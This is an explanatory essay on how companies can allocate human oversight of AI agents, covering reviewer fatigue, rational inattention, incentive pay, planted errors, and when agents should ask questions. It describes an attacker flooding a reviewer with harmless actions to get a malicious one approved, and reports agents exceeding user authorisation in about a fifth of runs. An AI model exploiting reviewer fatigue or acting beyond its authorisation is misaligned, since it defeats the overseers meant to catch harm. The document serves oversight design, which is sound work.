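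The condition does have an exact meaning in reinforcement learning, where developers train a model by rewarding some results and penalising others. If a violation earns 1 point when it goes unnoticed and loses 9 when a check catches it, training tends to encourage the violation if checks catch it less than 10% of the time. Here the developer chooses g and F, and the penalty works by changing the model, whether or not the model minds it. An overseer's checks on a deployed agent don't change it in this way unless the developer uses the results in later training.

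Deterrence applies much more directly to the people behind an agent. Suppose a contractor saves $1,000 by switching off a safeguard and would owe a $9,000 penalty if the company found out. Randomly inspecting 10% of contractors' settings would be enough to deter this, provided that an inspection always reveals the change.

Concentrating attention can also improve detection, apart from any fear it creates. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a result by Avenhaus and Kilgour for an inspector with two parties to watch. The inspector should spend all the effort on one party, chosen at random, if each additional unit of effort adds more to the chance of detection than the last, and should divide the effort if each adds less. An overseer who needs ten minutes to understand what an agent is doing will learn little from two five-minute looks at different agents, so she should spend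 all ten minutes on one of them.

For the price agents, a mostly regular schedule with a little randomness is sensible. If the overseer varies the interval between one and three hours, with every length equally likely, the average loss from unnoticed faults rises only from $3 to $3.25 an hour. In return, she avoids always missing something that happens at the same time each day, such as a price update that runs just after her usual look.

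## When attention is not a fixed amount

The plans so far, for reviews and for looks, divide a fixed number of equally good minutes. Real attention is *elastic*, meaning its amount or quality changes with its price, the stakes, the workload and the reviewer's trust in the agent. In the simplest case, a company can buy more of it.

### Buying more minutes

Each extra minute of the first overseer's time has a shadow price of $4 and costs $1.50, so the wholesaler should keep buying her time until she reaches 480 minutes a day and reviews every high-stakes and middling action. The extra four hours cost $360 and reduce the expected loss by $960, from $3,500 to $2,540.

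This depends on how well she reviews middling actions. Each review costs $6 and each action's expected loss is $20, so reviewing pays only if she catches at least 30% of the harmful actions. If a test showed that she caught only 13.6% of all harmful actions, as Anthropic's testers did, the company should shorten her day to the 120 minutes that the high-stakes actions need.

### When a longer day makes the reviewer worse

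Suppose the longer day tires her, and her catch rate falls on every review, even of large payments. On the short day, she prevents 80% of the $10,600 of expected loss that she reviews, or $8,480. On the long day, she reviews $11,800 of expected loss, so she prevents more only if her catch rate stays above 8,480 ÷ 11,800, or about 72%. Counting the $360 of extra pay raises that threshold to about 75%. A drop of five to eight percentage points would therefore cancel the benefit of doubling her hours.

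If she reviews the large payments while she is fresh, tiredness lowers her catch rate only on the 60 additional middling payments. Reviewing those remains worthwhile until the rate falls below 30%. But payments don't all arrive in the morning. The company could instead pay a second person for the extra four hours, at the same price per minute and without tiring anyone.

Turan, whose three model reviewers disagreed about which of 125 coding actions were risky, used the same actions to simulate a human reviewer who tires. The simulated reviewer is perfect up to some number of reviews, the *capacity*, and then gets worse by two percentage points with each further review:

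reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (number of reviews beyond capacity), but never below 0.2

An automated guard scores each action for risk and escalates those above a threshold to a human reviewer. An intermediate threshold is safest, because a high one lets dangerous actions through and a low one sends the reviewer so many actions that they tire and approve dangerous ones.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard escalates everything |
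|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan acknowledges assuming this fatigue curve rather than measuring it. Any curve that falls steeply enough will make escalating everything worse than escalating somewhat less, so the simulation shows how the trade-off works but can't establish that real reviewers face it. The 64% to 72% range is also a poor guide for choosing settings, because Turan counted 83 of the 125 actions (66%) as dangerous, and even a perfect guard would have escalated about two-thirds of them. At the wholesaler, where 0.2% of actions are harmful, the safest share to escalate would probably be far lower.

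An attacker can exploit the same curve. In another of Turan's simulations, the attacker sent a stream of harmless actions before a malicious one, to exhaust a reviewer with a capacity of 25. When the guard escalated 88% of routine actions, the malicious action was approved 40% of the time after 50 harmless ones. Lowering the escalation rate to 26% only delayed the attack, which began to succeed once the attacker had sent about 100 harmless actions.

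### When the reviewer expects to find nothing

Anthropic's testers stopped only about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, before they had seen many prompts, so tiredness can't explain the low rate. They may have expected every prompt to be harmless. In the economic theory of *rational inattention*, people choose how much information to take in, given that doing so takes time and effort. By this account, someone who approves a prompt without reading it has judged, perhaps correctly, that reading it isn't worth the effort.

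Christopher Sims introduced the theory in 2003. It measures information by how much it reduces uncertainty, and uncertainty by *entropy*. If a reviewer thinks that an action is harmful with probability p, her entropy is:

entropy = −p × ln(p) − (1 − p) × ln(1 − p)

The unit is the *nat*. Learning how a fair coin landed takes 0.69 nats. If 1% of actions are harmful, learning for certain whether a given action is harmful takes 0.056 nats on average, because the overseer was already almost sure that it wasn't.

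The theory comes in two versions. In the fixed-capacity version, information is free up to a limit and unobtainable beyond it, so higher stakes can change what a person attends to but not how much she takes in. This is the closest relative of the overseer's 240 minutes. In the cost-per-unit version, she can always take in more at a price. Mu, Zheng and Trott (2022), in *Solving Dynamic Principal-Agent Problems with a Rationally Inattentive Principal*, apply this version to a manager who pays for attention to employees' work. With κ as the price of one nat, the manager maximises:

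expected payoff − κ × information taken in

Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay worked out in 2015 what a person with this goal would do. She chooses partly by habit and partly by what she learns:

chance of choosing A in a given case = P(A) × exp(payoff of A ÷ κ) ÷ the sum of the same expression over all options

P(A) is how often she chooses A overall, and the payoffs are those in the case at hand. If κ is very high, exp(payoff ÷ κ) is close to 1 for every option, so she chooses each option about as often as she does overall, whatever the case. If κ is very low, she almost always picks the best option.

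### A worked case

Suppose the reviewer loses 10 points for approving a harmful action, 1 point for blocking a harmless one, and none for a correct decision. She also loses 2.5 points for each nat of information she acquires.

The choice formula gives two ratios between the actions she approves and those she blocks. The harmful share of approved actions is e^(−10/2.5), or 0.018, times the harmful share of blocked actions. The harmless share of approved actions is e^(1/2.5), or 1.49, times the harmless share of blocked actions. Because the harmful and harmless shares in each group add up to 100%, these ratios imply that 0.61% of approved actions and 33.4% of blocked actions are harmful.

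These two numbers don't depend on how often the agent errs. If fewer than 0.61% of its actions are harmful, the reviewer approves everything without reading, because no amount of reading is worth the attention it takes. If more than 33.4% are harmful, she blocks everything without reading. Between the two, she reads just enough that 0.61% of the actions she approves are harmful.

| Agent's error rate | Actions she blocks | Catch rate | Harmful actions carried out, as a share of all actions |
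|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.7% | 96% | 0.44% |
| 5% | 13.4% | 89% | 0.53% |
| 2% | 4.2% | 71% | 0.59% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 40% | 0.60% |
| 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0.50% |

Halving the agent's error rate from 1% to 0.5% reduces the harm carried out only from 0.60% to 0.50%, because the reviewer stops reading. Reducing the error rate from 10% to 1% increases the harm carried out. A more accurate agent is still better overall, because the reviewer wrongly blocks far fewer harmless actions. Counting both kinds of mistake, the total penalty per 100 actions is 14.2 points when the agent errs 5% of the time, 6.8 points at 1% and 5.0 points at 0.5%. But a company that bought the better agent mainly to prevent serious harm would get less protection than it expected.

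Where the errors fall matters a great deal. Suppose the agent errs 1% of the time overall, but all its errors are in one recognisable tenth of its work, where it errs 10% of the time. The reviewer can read that tenth carefully and ignore the rest. Harmful actions carried out then drop from 0.60% of all actions to 0.04%.

Only the ratio of the penalties to the effort of getting information matters in this model. Doubling both penalties lowers the threshold for reading from 0.61% to about 0.02%, and halving the effort has the same effect. A company could reduce the effort by putting relevant facts, such as a recent change of bank details, on the approval screen.

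In the model, learning about a rare event takes little attention because there is little uncertainty to remove. This is unrealistic, since a payment request takes as long to read when fraud is rare as when it is common. If reading each request took a fixed amount of attention, the reviewer would still stop reading below some rate of harm, but the other figures would change.

Real decisions also involve more than two possibilities. In *Does AI Help or Harm?*, Chen, Lin and Huang (2026) study people who receive AI advice and then decide how much more to find out. They prove that advice never worsens the final decisions on average when only two states are possible, such as harmful and harmless, but that it can when there are three. In their example, treatment helps a low-risk patient a little, helps a severely ill one a lot, and harms one with a condition that rules it out. Advice can leave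 the doctor sure enough to skip tests that would have been worth doing. With four states, it can also shift attention from the most important distinctions to less important ones. An agent's actions can be wrong in many ways, so a risk label on each request could lead a reviewer to check too little or to check for the wrong things.

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) provides some direct evidence that apparent certainty reduces effort. People worked less hard when they saw confident AI predictions. They also gave those predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information, so they were not simply deferring to the AI.

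### Paying people to check a reliable agent

The 10-point penalty in the worked case is the reviewer's own loss. A clerk who approves a forged payment doesn't lose the company's $50,000 herself, so she has less reason to read carefully than the company would like. An obvious remedy is to pay her for accurate results.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School showed in *The Human-AI Contracting Paradox* (2025) that this becomes very expensive as AI improves. According to Wharton's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply because reviewers spend their effort on output that is almost always right. A company may then rationally delay a better AI, accept its occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. The summary also recommends AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others.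 Concentrated errors have the same advantage in the worked case.

Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a more general version. The AI errs with probability p, and a reviewer who makes effort e corrects an error with probability q(e). If she earns a reward R for each correct result, a little more effort raises her expected pay only when the AI has erred. She therefore increases her effort until:

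R × p × (gain in q from a little more effort) = cost of that effort

To get the same effort, R has to grow in proportion to 1/p. Suppose the effort of catching 80% of errors costs her the equivalent of 32 cents per item, and full effort would cost 50 cents.

| AI's error rate | Reward per correct result for an 80% catch rate |
|---|---|
| 10% | $8 |
| 1% | $80 |
| 0.1% | $800 |

The employer pays this on nearly every item, since nearly every item is correct. More elaborate rules, such as a bonus for a perfect month, may cost less, but Yin and colleagues prove that the payment still grows without limit as errors become rarer.

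The proof assumes that pay can't be negative. If the reviewer owed $80 for each error in her results, she would make the same effort, and at a 1% error rate her fines would average only 16 cents an item. Few employers can collect fines on that scale, least of all for a $50,000 payment. The threat of dismissal works similarly, but the most she can lose is her job.

Yin and colleagues' own solution is for the employer to plant errors in a small, random share of the AI's outputs and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. If one item in 20 has a planted error and the bonus is $16, she again makes enough effort to catch 80%, and the bonuses cost an average of 64 cents an item however reliable the AI is. She must not be able to recognise planted errors without doing the check. Yin and colleagues tested the scheme with simulated reviewers who follow the theory, so how well it works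 on people is still unknown.

Planted errors would also help in the worked case, because the reviewer would expect errors more often. Suppose the agent errs 0.5% of the time, so she isn't reading at all. The company then plants errors in 1% of the actions she sees, and she loses the usual 10 points for each one she misses. About 1.5% of what she sees is now harmful, which makes reading worthwhile. She catches 60% of the real errors, so harmful actions that get carried out fall from 0.50% to 0.20% of all actions, but she also wrongly blocks 1.8% of actions. Similarly, when Wolfe and colleagues gave searchers bursts of frequent targets, the searchers found more targets and raised more false alarms.

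Whether planting errors is worthwhile depends on how much more the company loses than the reviewer when she misses a harmful action. For every 100 actions, planting errors adds about 8 points of loss through her extra attention and wrongful blocks. If the company loses 10 points per miss, as she does, planting errors prevents only 3 points of loss, and the company should let her approve without reading. If the company loses 100 points per miss, planting errors prevents 30 points of loss and is worthwhile.

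### Small differences in skill

Pay and expectations being equal, the ability to check still varies. In *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), a worker can do a task herself, give it to an AI and check the result, or pass the result on unchecked. A first bit of checking is worth her while only if:

chance the AI is wrong × her gain from a correction × share of errors that a unit of effort finds > cost of that unit

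If the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 95%, it is wrong a seventh as often, so the overseer has to be seven times as good at finding errors before checking is worthwhile.

The worker's payoff is also linear in the share of tasks she delegates, so she delegates all of them or none. Two people with almost the same ability can therefore make opposite choices. Huang and colleagues show that AI can make good checkers more valuable to an employer and poor checkers less valuable, even if everyone acts rationally and the AI improves task results. The model doesn't establish how common this is, but it is a reason to be careful with team averages, since an average catch rate of 50% could come from one person who catches nearly everything and another who has stopped looking.

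Ability also changes with use. Bauer (2026), in *The Institutional Window*, considers the skill that people need when the AI fails, which he assumes they gain from failures and lose over time. To keep it constant, they must work through at least this share of cases themselves instead of approving the AI's output:

minimum share = forgetting rate ÷ (learning rate × AI's failure rate + forgetting rate)

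The share of work that people keep rises as failures become rarer. Bauer estimates it at 75% for software development, where he puts the failure rate at 30%, and 92% for radiology, where he puts it at 10%. Keeping that much work would give up most of the time the AI saves. The result follows largely from the assumption that people learn only from failures as they happen. If they can also learn from old or planted failures, they need far fewer live cases.

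The evidence that skill fades is also contested. Bauer cites a 2025 study of experienced doctors whose detection rate for precancerous growths in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after they began using AI in other examinations. The study was observational, and other researchers dispute whether AI caused the decline. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) raise a longer-term worry that if AI takes over junior staff's routine work, fewer people will gain the experience they would later need to check it. Companies would then pay more for each minute of competent oversight, even if they addressed fatigue or incentives.

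### Whether people behave as the theory predicts

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the theory with students in New York. A screen showed 100 red and blue balls, and the right answer depended on how many were red. There was no time limit, so anyone willing to count could have been right every time, but few were.

One experiment tested whether people choose how closely to look. Participants could take a safe payment of 50 points or bet that there were 51 red balls instead of 49. Winning the bet paid only slightly more than the safe payment, and losing it paid less, so looking closely was hardly worthwhile. The researchers then added a third option that paid 100 points if there were 49 red balls and nothing if there were 51. This gave people a reason to look closely, and when they did, they often found that the original bet was the right choice.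 When there were 51 red balls, they chose it 55.6% of the time, up from 28.3%. If the quality of their attention had been fixed, an extra option could only have drawn choices away from the bet.

In another experiment, 52 people earned a 5%, 40%, 70% or 95% chance of winning $40 for a correct answer. Accuracy rose from 67% at the lowest reward to 75% at the highest. The fixed-capacity version predicts no increase, so Dean and Neligh reject it. Four-fifths of participants behaved in a way consistent with weighing the reward against the effort of attention.

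But people's accuracy rose far less with the reward than the formula with a constant κ predicts. A κ that fits 67% accuracy at the lowest reward implies almost perfect accuracy when the reward is 19 times as high. Averaging over people with different values of κ can exaggerate this gap, but it also appeared for individuals. In 221 comparisons, a person's accuracy rose significantly less than predicted 66 times and significantly more only eight times.

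The theory's most important prediction for oversight is that people stop looking altogether once one answer is likely enough. Dean and Neligh tested this by varying how likely each answer was. They predicted who would stop from each person's choices when both answers were equally likely. About 30% of the people predicted to stop always chose the likelier answer, compared with at most 13% of the others. The results match the theory's direction, but the cut-off is much less sharp than the 0.61% in the worked case suggests. Many reviewers will probably keep glancing at requests after it stops being worthwhile, and they may still catch a blatant problem.

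The fourth experiment explains why blatant problems are different. The formula predicts equal accuracy wherever the payoffs are equal, but participants made more mistakes when the number of red balls was close to the dividing line. Similarly, a forged account number that differs from the real one by two digits is harder to spot than a payment to an unknown company, even when the loss would be the same.

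These were small rewards for a dull task. People might be much more careful if a mistake could lose them a lot of money. *Cognitive Biases* (Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi. The students worked on problems that people often get wrong, for a bonus of up to either $1.30 or $130. The larger sum was more than a typical participant's monthly income.

The hundredfold increase in the bonus made people spend about 40% longer on the problems but hardly improved their answers. The gain was statistically significant on only one of the six types of task, a test in which the first answer that comes to mind is wrong. Even with the high bonus, 40% to 90% of answers were wrong. Enke and colleagues had asked 68 researchers for predictions beforehand, and they expected performance to improve by a quarter.

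In one of the problems, participants learned that 1% of women screened have breast cancer, that the test detects 80% of cases, and that it wrongly flags 9.6% of healthy women. They had to say how likely a woman with a positive test is to have cancer. The answer is about 8%, and most people guess much higher. An overseer has to make the same kind of judgment when monitoring software flags a payment.

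The two sets of experiments suggest that higher stakes make people spend more time and effort, which helps those who already know what to look for. Counting balls takes only patience, but the programmers who missed silent defects often did try to check the code, using tests that could not have found the error. In theory, doubling the penalties has the same effect as halving the effort needed to get information. For people, making information easier to get seems to help more, because clearer evidence can give them understanding that a larger bonus cannot.

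### Attention taken from other tasks

A reviewer who concentrates harder on one thing may be neglecting another. In *Interventions and Cognitive Spillovers*, Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch (2022) gave people two tasks at once and raised the incentives for one or steered their attention to it. People made better choices in that task and relied less on its default option, but made worse choices in the other.

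The losses cancelled the gains, so the interventions made essentially no difference to people's total earnings. The other task suffered most when the choices were complex and when people had less cognitive capacity to spare. *Replication Report on Altmann et al. (2022)* (Bachler, Erhart and Holzknecht, 2023) reproduced all the main findings from the original data, and the results held up in two further checks. This confirms the analysis but doesn't show that a new group of people would behave the same way.

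Shifting attention from some actions to others can produce a net gain when the stakes are unequal. Suppose the wholesaler adds a prominent warning to large payments, which raises the overseer's catch rate on them from 80% to 90% but halves her catch rate on the 30 middling actions she reviews, from 80% to 40%. The warning prevents another $1,000 of expected loss a day on payments and allows another $240 on the middling actions. The net benefit is $760 a day, which the company would overstate by almost a third if it measured only payments. If it then added a warning to every kind of action, it would probably lose this benefit, because the warnings would compete for the overseer's attention.

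The effect also works in reverse. In a later laboratory experiment, reported in *The Double Dividend of Attention-Releasing Policies*, Altmann, Grunewald and Radbruch simplified one of two tasks or gave it a good default. This left people with more attention, and they did better at both tasks. Better defaults for middling actions could therefore improve the review of payments. The company would miss this benefit if it judged each class of action separately.

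### Too little to do

Too many reviews can wear a person out, but researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have found that people can also perform worse when they have too little to do. In 2002, Mark Young and Neville Stanton suggested that this happens because a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit an undemanding task, so she has less available when something suddenly goes wrong. They called this *malleable attentional resources theory*.

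Young and Stanton had people drive a simulator with different amounts of automation and do a second task when they had attention to spare. When more of the driving was automated, people gave fewer correct answers per second spent looking at the second task. Young and Stanton took this as a sign of reduced attentional capacity. Boredom or a wandering mind could produce the same result, and the cause may not matter much to an employer.

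Low workload isn't always harmful. In the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and colleagues, people missed many automation failures only when they also had other tasks. Giving a bored overseer an unrelated job could therefore cause them to miss more failures.

Reviewing actions from a lower class is a more promising way to fill the time. If the wholesaler restricted its overseer to the ten large payments, she would spend two hours of an eight-hour day reviewing and six hours waiting. Reviewing middling actions in those six hours would keep her practised at the same kind of judgment and prevent $4 of losses a minute. If she can't review them all without tiring, she should review some and take breaks. The fatigue and underload theories together imply that her catch rate will be highest at some moderate workload, which the company would have to find by testing.

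### Choosing a model

A fixed budget is still a good model of attention for a dedicated reviewer who has a manageable queue, full evidence and a catch rate that stays about the same all day. For anyone else, the pattern of their mistakes is the best guide to which model fits.

| What the company observes | Model that fits | Sensible first change |
|---|---|---|
| Steady catch rate, with worthwhile reviews left undone | Attention at a price | Add reviewers until another minute prevents less than it costs |
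| Good catch rate early on, falling during a session and recovering after a break | Fatigue | Shorten sessions and review the highest stakes first |
| Low catch rate from the first request, with harm rare | Rational inattention | Make evidence quicker to read and send fewer harmless requests |
| Better results in one class and worse in another after a change | Attention drawn between tasks | Judge the change by total loss |
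| Slow or poor responses after long quiet periods | Underload | Add useful reviews of lower-stakes actions |

Fatigue and low expectations are easy to confuse, because a reviewer who sees 50 harmless requests in a row may get tired and may also learn that reading them is pointless. Either effect would fit the decline that Anthropic measured over a session. A break should restore a tired reviewer, but it won't change what a reviewer has learned to expect. To tell the two apart, the company could compare catch rates just before and just after breaks, using requests of similar difficulty.

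Rational inattention probably best describes someone who approves an agent's prompts while doing her own work, and dividing her attention between tasks makes matters worse. Neither more hours nor a sterner warning about the stakes will help her much. The wholesaler's overseer is better placed if she has the supplier's history on the screen and 12 minutes for each large payment. Her employer can use the fixed-budget ranking to decide what she reviews, then extend her day in steps, stopping if her catch rate on the large payments starts to fall.

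## When an agent should ask

When an overseer looks at a running agent, she picks the moment. When the agent asks her something, the agent picks it, so it needs a rule for deciding whether a question is worth her time. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, take one from decision theory. The agent estimates how well it would do by acting now. It then considers each answer it might get, how likely that answer is, and how well it would do by acting on it:

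value of a question = expected result after an answer − expected result of acting now

The agent should ask if this value exceeds the cost of interrupting her and waiting.

Suppose the wholesaler's overseer tells an agent to reorder "the usual boxes", and past orders make the agent 90% sure which size she means. The wrong boxes would cost the company $200, so ordering now has an expected loss of $20, and a question that settles the size is worth $20. Answering takes two minutes of her time at $4 a minute and delays the order by an hour, which costs another $2. The agent should ask, because the question costs $10 and is worth $20. If the company could return the wrong boxes for $50, the question would be worth $5, and the agent should order without asking.

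The agent is 90% sure in both cases, so a rule such as "ask when less than 95% sure" would give the wrong result in one of them. The agent's confidence also doesn't show whether an answer would change what it does. Asking her is no use if the agent would place the same order whatever she replied.

Dong and colleagues tested the rule on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. They varied the penalty for asking a question, and the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But within each condition, every question carried the same penalty. A fixed penalty makes little sense when several agents share one person, because the value of two minutes of her time depends on which other agents are waiting and whether they could manage without her.

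### Several agents and one person

Wang and colleagues, whose two coding agents were waiting for the same person, model this situation in full. Each agent has a task with one missing detail, such as the latest acceptable delivery date for a purchase. In each period, the agent can search old records for the detail, do work that doesn't depend on it, or wait. It can also submit a question and keep searching or working while it waits for an answer. If it finds the detail before the person answers, it withdraws the question.

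The person is available in each period with probability a and answers at most one question at a time. A central controller decides what each agent does and which question she answers. It tries to minimise the sum of four penalties: one for the delay of each unfinished task, one for each search, one for each question submitted (the interruption), and one for each answer.

An agent doesn't know whether the detail is in the records at all. Let p be the probability that it is, and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is:

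pα(1 − α)^k ÷ (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k)

If p is 60% and α is 50%, the first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 14% after two and 8% after three, because each failure makes it more likely that the detail was never written down.

An agent with no other work left needs only to count its failures. Wang and colleagues prove that its best plan is to search until the count reaches a threshold, then ask. After asking, it should keep searching while the person is away, as long as:

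chance of success × (cost of an answer + delay cost per period ÷ a) > cost of a search

The bracketed term is the person's effort in answering plus an average wait of 1/a periods, both of which a successful search would save. Suppose she is available half the time, an answer and a period of delay each count as a loss of 1, and a search counts as a loss of 0.1. A successful search then saves 1 + 2 = 3, and with the probabilities above, the agent should keep searching until five searches have failed.

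The higher the penalty for interrupting her, the longer the agent should search before it first asks. At a penalty of 1.5 or less, it should ask at once and search while it waits. At 3, it should ask after one failed search, at 8 after three, and at 60 after six.

An agent with other work to do might seem to have less reason to hurry. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can be true. Keep the same costs, with an interruption charge of 1, and suppose there is a 50% chance that the detail is in the records and one search settles whether it is. The expected total costs are:

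| | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask at once, search if the person is away |
|---|---|---|
| No other work | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do loses little by searching, and half the time it spares the person a question. If the agent has other work, a search uses up a period it could have spent working, while an answer from the person takes none of its time. Asking at once raises the chance from 50% to 75% that the person has to answer, but it slightly reduces the total loss. Without the option to withdraw, though, the agent with other work should search first. A company that rewards agents for asking rarely could therefore be slowing its own work.

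### Which question to answer first

Wang and colleagues use a small example to show why no rule that scores each waiting question and has the overseer answer the highest first can always be right. In the example, the person is always available, one search settles whether a detail is in the records, and searches and questions carry almost no penalty. Task A has a delay penalty of 4 per period and a 75% chance that its detail is in the records. Task B has a delay penalty of 1 and a 10% chance that its detail is there. Task C has a delay penalty of 0.5, and only the person knows the answer.

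| Waiting tasks | Total cost if she answers A first | Total cost if she answers B first |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.135 |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 |

With only A and B waiting, she should answer A. Once C joins the queue, she should answer B instead, because A will probably find its own answer in the meantime, leaving her free for C. Nothing about A or B has changed, so any score based on each task alone misorders them in one of the two cases.

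Wang and colleagues' *pairwise policy* approximates the best plan by solving smaller problems. It calculates what each task would cost if the person handled only that task, then adds the extra cost of sharing her between each pair of tasks. For example, if only she can help two agents and she is there half the time, the less urgent one waits two extra periods on average. If its delay cost is 1 per period, sharing her adds a cost of 2. In each period, the policy chooses whatever minimises the immediate cost plus this estimate of future costs.

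On 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy's cost averaged 0.07% above the optimum and never exceeded it by more than 1.87%. Its cost was 18% lower than always asking, 29% lower than searching once and then asking, and 31% lower than asking in random order. Wang and colleagues prove only that the policy is optimal with at most two unresolved details, and that its cost is at most twice the optimum once no search can succeed.

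Most of the savings came from weighing searching against asking for each agent separately. A version that did this but ignored the queue for the shared person averaged only 1.24% above the optimum. Accounting for the queue matters more with more agents. In simulations of larger groups, the pairwise policy's saving over that version grew from 2.3% with four tasks to 12.1% with 48. When language models carried out purchasing tasks and a script answered their questions, the saving averaged 11.2% if the "person" was scarce and searching was expensive, though there were only ten cases and the results varied widely. When the "person" was always available, the saving was 2% or nothing.

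The policy also needs estimates of p, α and a. When the controller's estimate of the person's availability was 20 percentage points too low, its cost was at worst about 10% above the optimum. In the model, nobody gives a wrong answer, no agent acts on a guess, and overseers can't answer several questions in a row, though real overseers tend to. A company with a handful of agents can probably get most of the benefit without the mathematics by letting agents keep working and searching after they ask, letting them withdraw questions, and putting every question in one queue.

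### Limiting the number of questions

A cruder solution is an *interruption budget*, which limits how many questions an agent may ask per task. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, tested these budgets with eight models on customer-service and shopping tasks, in which simulated customers revealed their preferences only when asked. Without a limit, the agents asked an average of 2.84 questions per session.

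Zhang and colleagues measured the burden on the customer by giving each question one point, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it wasn't worth asking. The score seems to reflect real burden. When two annotators compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, they found the one with the higher score more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties.

| Questions allowed | Reduction in burden | Share of the benefit of asking that remains |
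|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 80% |

The last column is a fairer measure of these limits than the share of total score the agents kept (86% to 94%), because agents that couldn't ask anything already scored fairly well. By that measure, a limit of three looks like a good tradeoff, but a limit of one seems to lower the score too much unless the customer's time is very valuable.

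Telling the agents to ask sparingly reduced the burden by only 16%. A version of Dong and colleagues' rule didn't reduce it at all. When three models had to use that rule within a fixed limit, they chose less valuable questions than without the rule and earned 4.6 fewer points for the same burden. This doesn't refute the rule, but the rule is only as good as the agent's estimates of what an answer is worth. Dong and colleagues restricted their agents to questions with a short list of possible answers, which makes those estimates easier.

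The models differed greatly in how well they asked questions. On telecom support tasks with no limit on questions, GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 on average and gained 31.9 points from them, while the much older GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5. At a plausible value for the customer's time, the three models that asked best performed best with a limit of two or three questions, and the other five with a limit of one. Agents that ask well should therefore be allowed to ask more than the others.

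Zhang and colleagues also had each model check its proposed questions against a record of the customer's earlier answers. This reduced the burden by another 13%. It removed 20% of the least valuable questions but only 5% of the most valuable. Without the record, the check removed good and bad questions alike.

Limits worked less well on research tasks, where they reduced the burden by only 16%. In the shopping tasks, even agents with no limit learned only 31% of the requirements the shopper had withheld, so their main problem was failing to ask the right questions.

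A limit also applies regardless of the stakes. After three questions, the software refuses the fourth and the agent carries on without an answer, even if the question was where to send $50,000. Zhang and colleagues exempted confirmations that the customer-service policy required, and the wholesaler should exempt approvals for high-stakes actions too. The limit would then apply only to questions that the agent chooses to ask.

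### How long a question can wait

Wang and colleagues assume that an agent can tell which work doesn't depend on the missing detail, but agents often guess the detail and build on it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones.

To measure how much such a delay lowers the chance of success, they removed one piece of information from each task and gave it back at a set point in the run. They used 84 versions of tasks and four models, in more than 6,000 runs. The figures below are the estimated chance that at least one of three attempts succeeds. "Goal" means the agent didn't know exactly what to produce, and "input" means it didn't know which data to use.

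| When the agent got the information | Tool use, goal | Tool use, input | Code repair, goal | Code repair, input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

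Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10% of a run, while clarifying the input stays useful until about halfway. Their conclusion about goals holds for the tool-use tasks, which took only six to 20 actions, but not for code repair, where learning the goal 90% of the way through was still much better than never learning it. On a third group of tasks, in a simulated office, agents mostly failed even with full information, and the timing made little difference. Each column in the table covers only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model, so small differences mean little.

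The safest reading is that an agent should settle what it is supposed to produce before it starts, and that how much it loses by waiting longer to ask varies a lot. Late answers also waste work. In the office tasks, up to 22% of the steps an agent took before a late answer were steps that a fully informed agent didn't take.

The models that Gulati and colleagues tested didn't time their own questions well. In 100 office sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked a question in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through and Claude asked its first halfway through.

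### Whether agents notice that they should ask

Newer models still often fail to ask. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users who leave some requirements unstated. On tasks that involved finding information, where users left out the most, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. The questions were also often poor. Of the models' 609 questions, 53% were about something the user had already said, and 24% were about something the user had left out.

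Good results can hide an agent's failure to ask for clarification. *EgoUseBench* (2026) reviewed 78 successful runs on tasks that called for clarification. In 69 of them, the agent picked the right item while the request was still ambiguous. It received a clarifying reply first in only three. An overseer who saw only the results would conclude that these agents didn't need to ask.

Agents also fail to ask for permission. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026), they went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, and the rate varied from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model and the software around it. They overstepped about as often when doing so would directly harm someone's safety or privacy as when it wouldn't. If high stakes don't make an agent more careful, the overseer can't rely on it to ask before taking the most dangerous actions.

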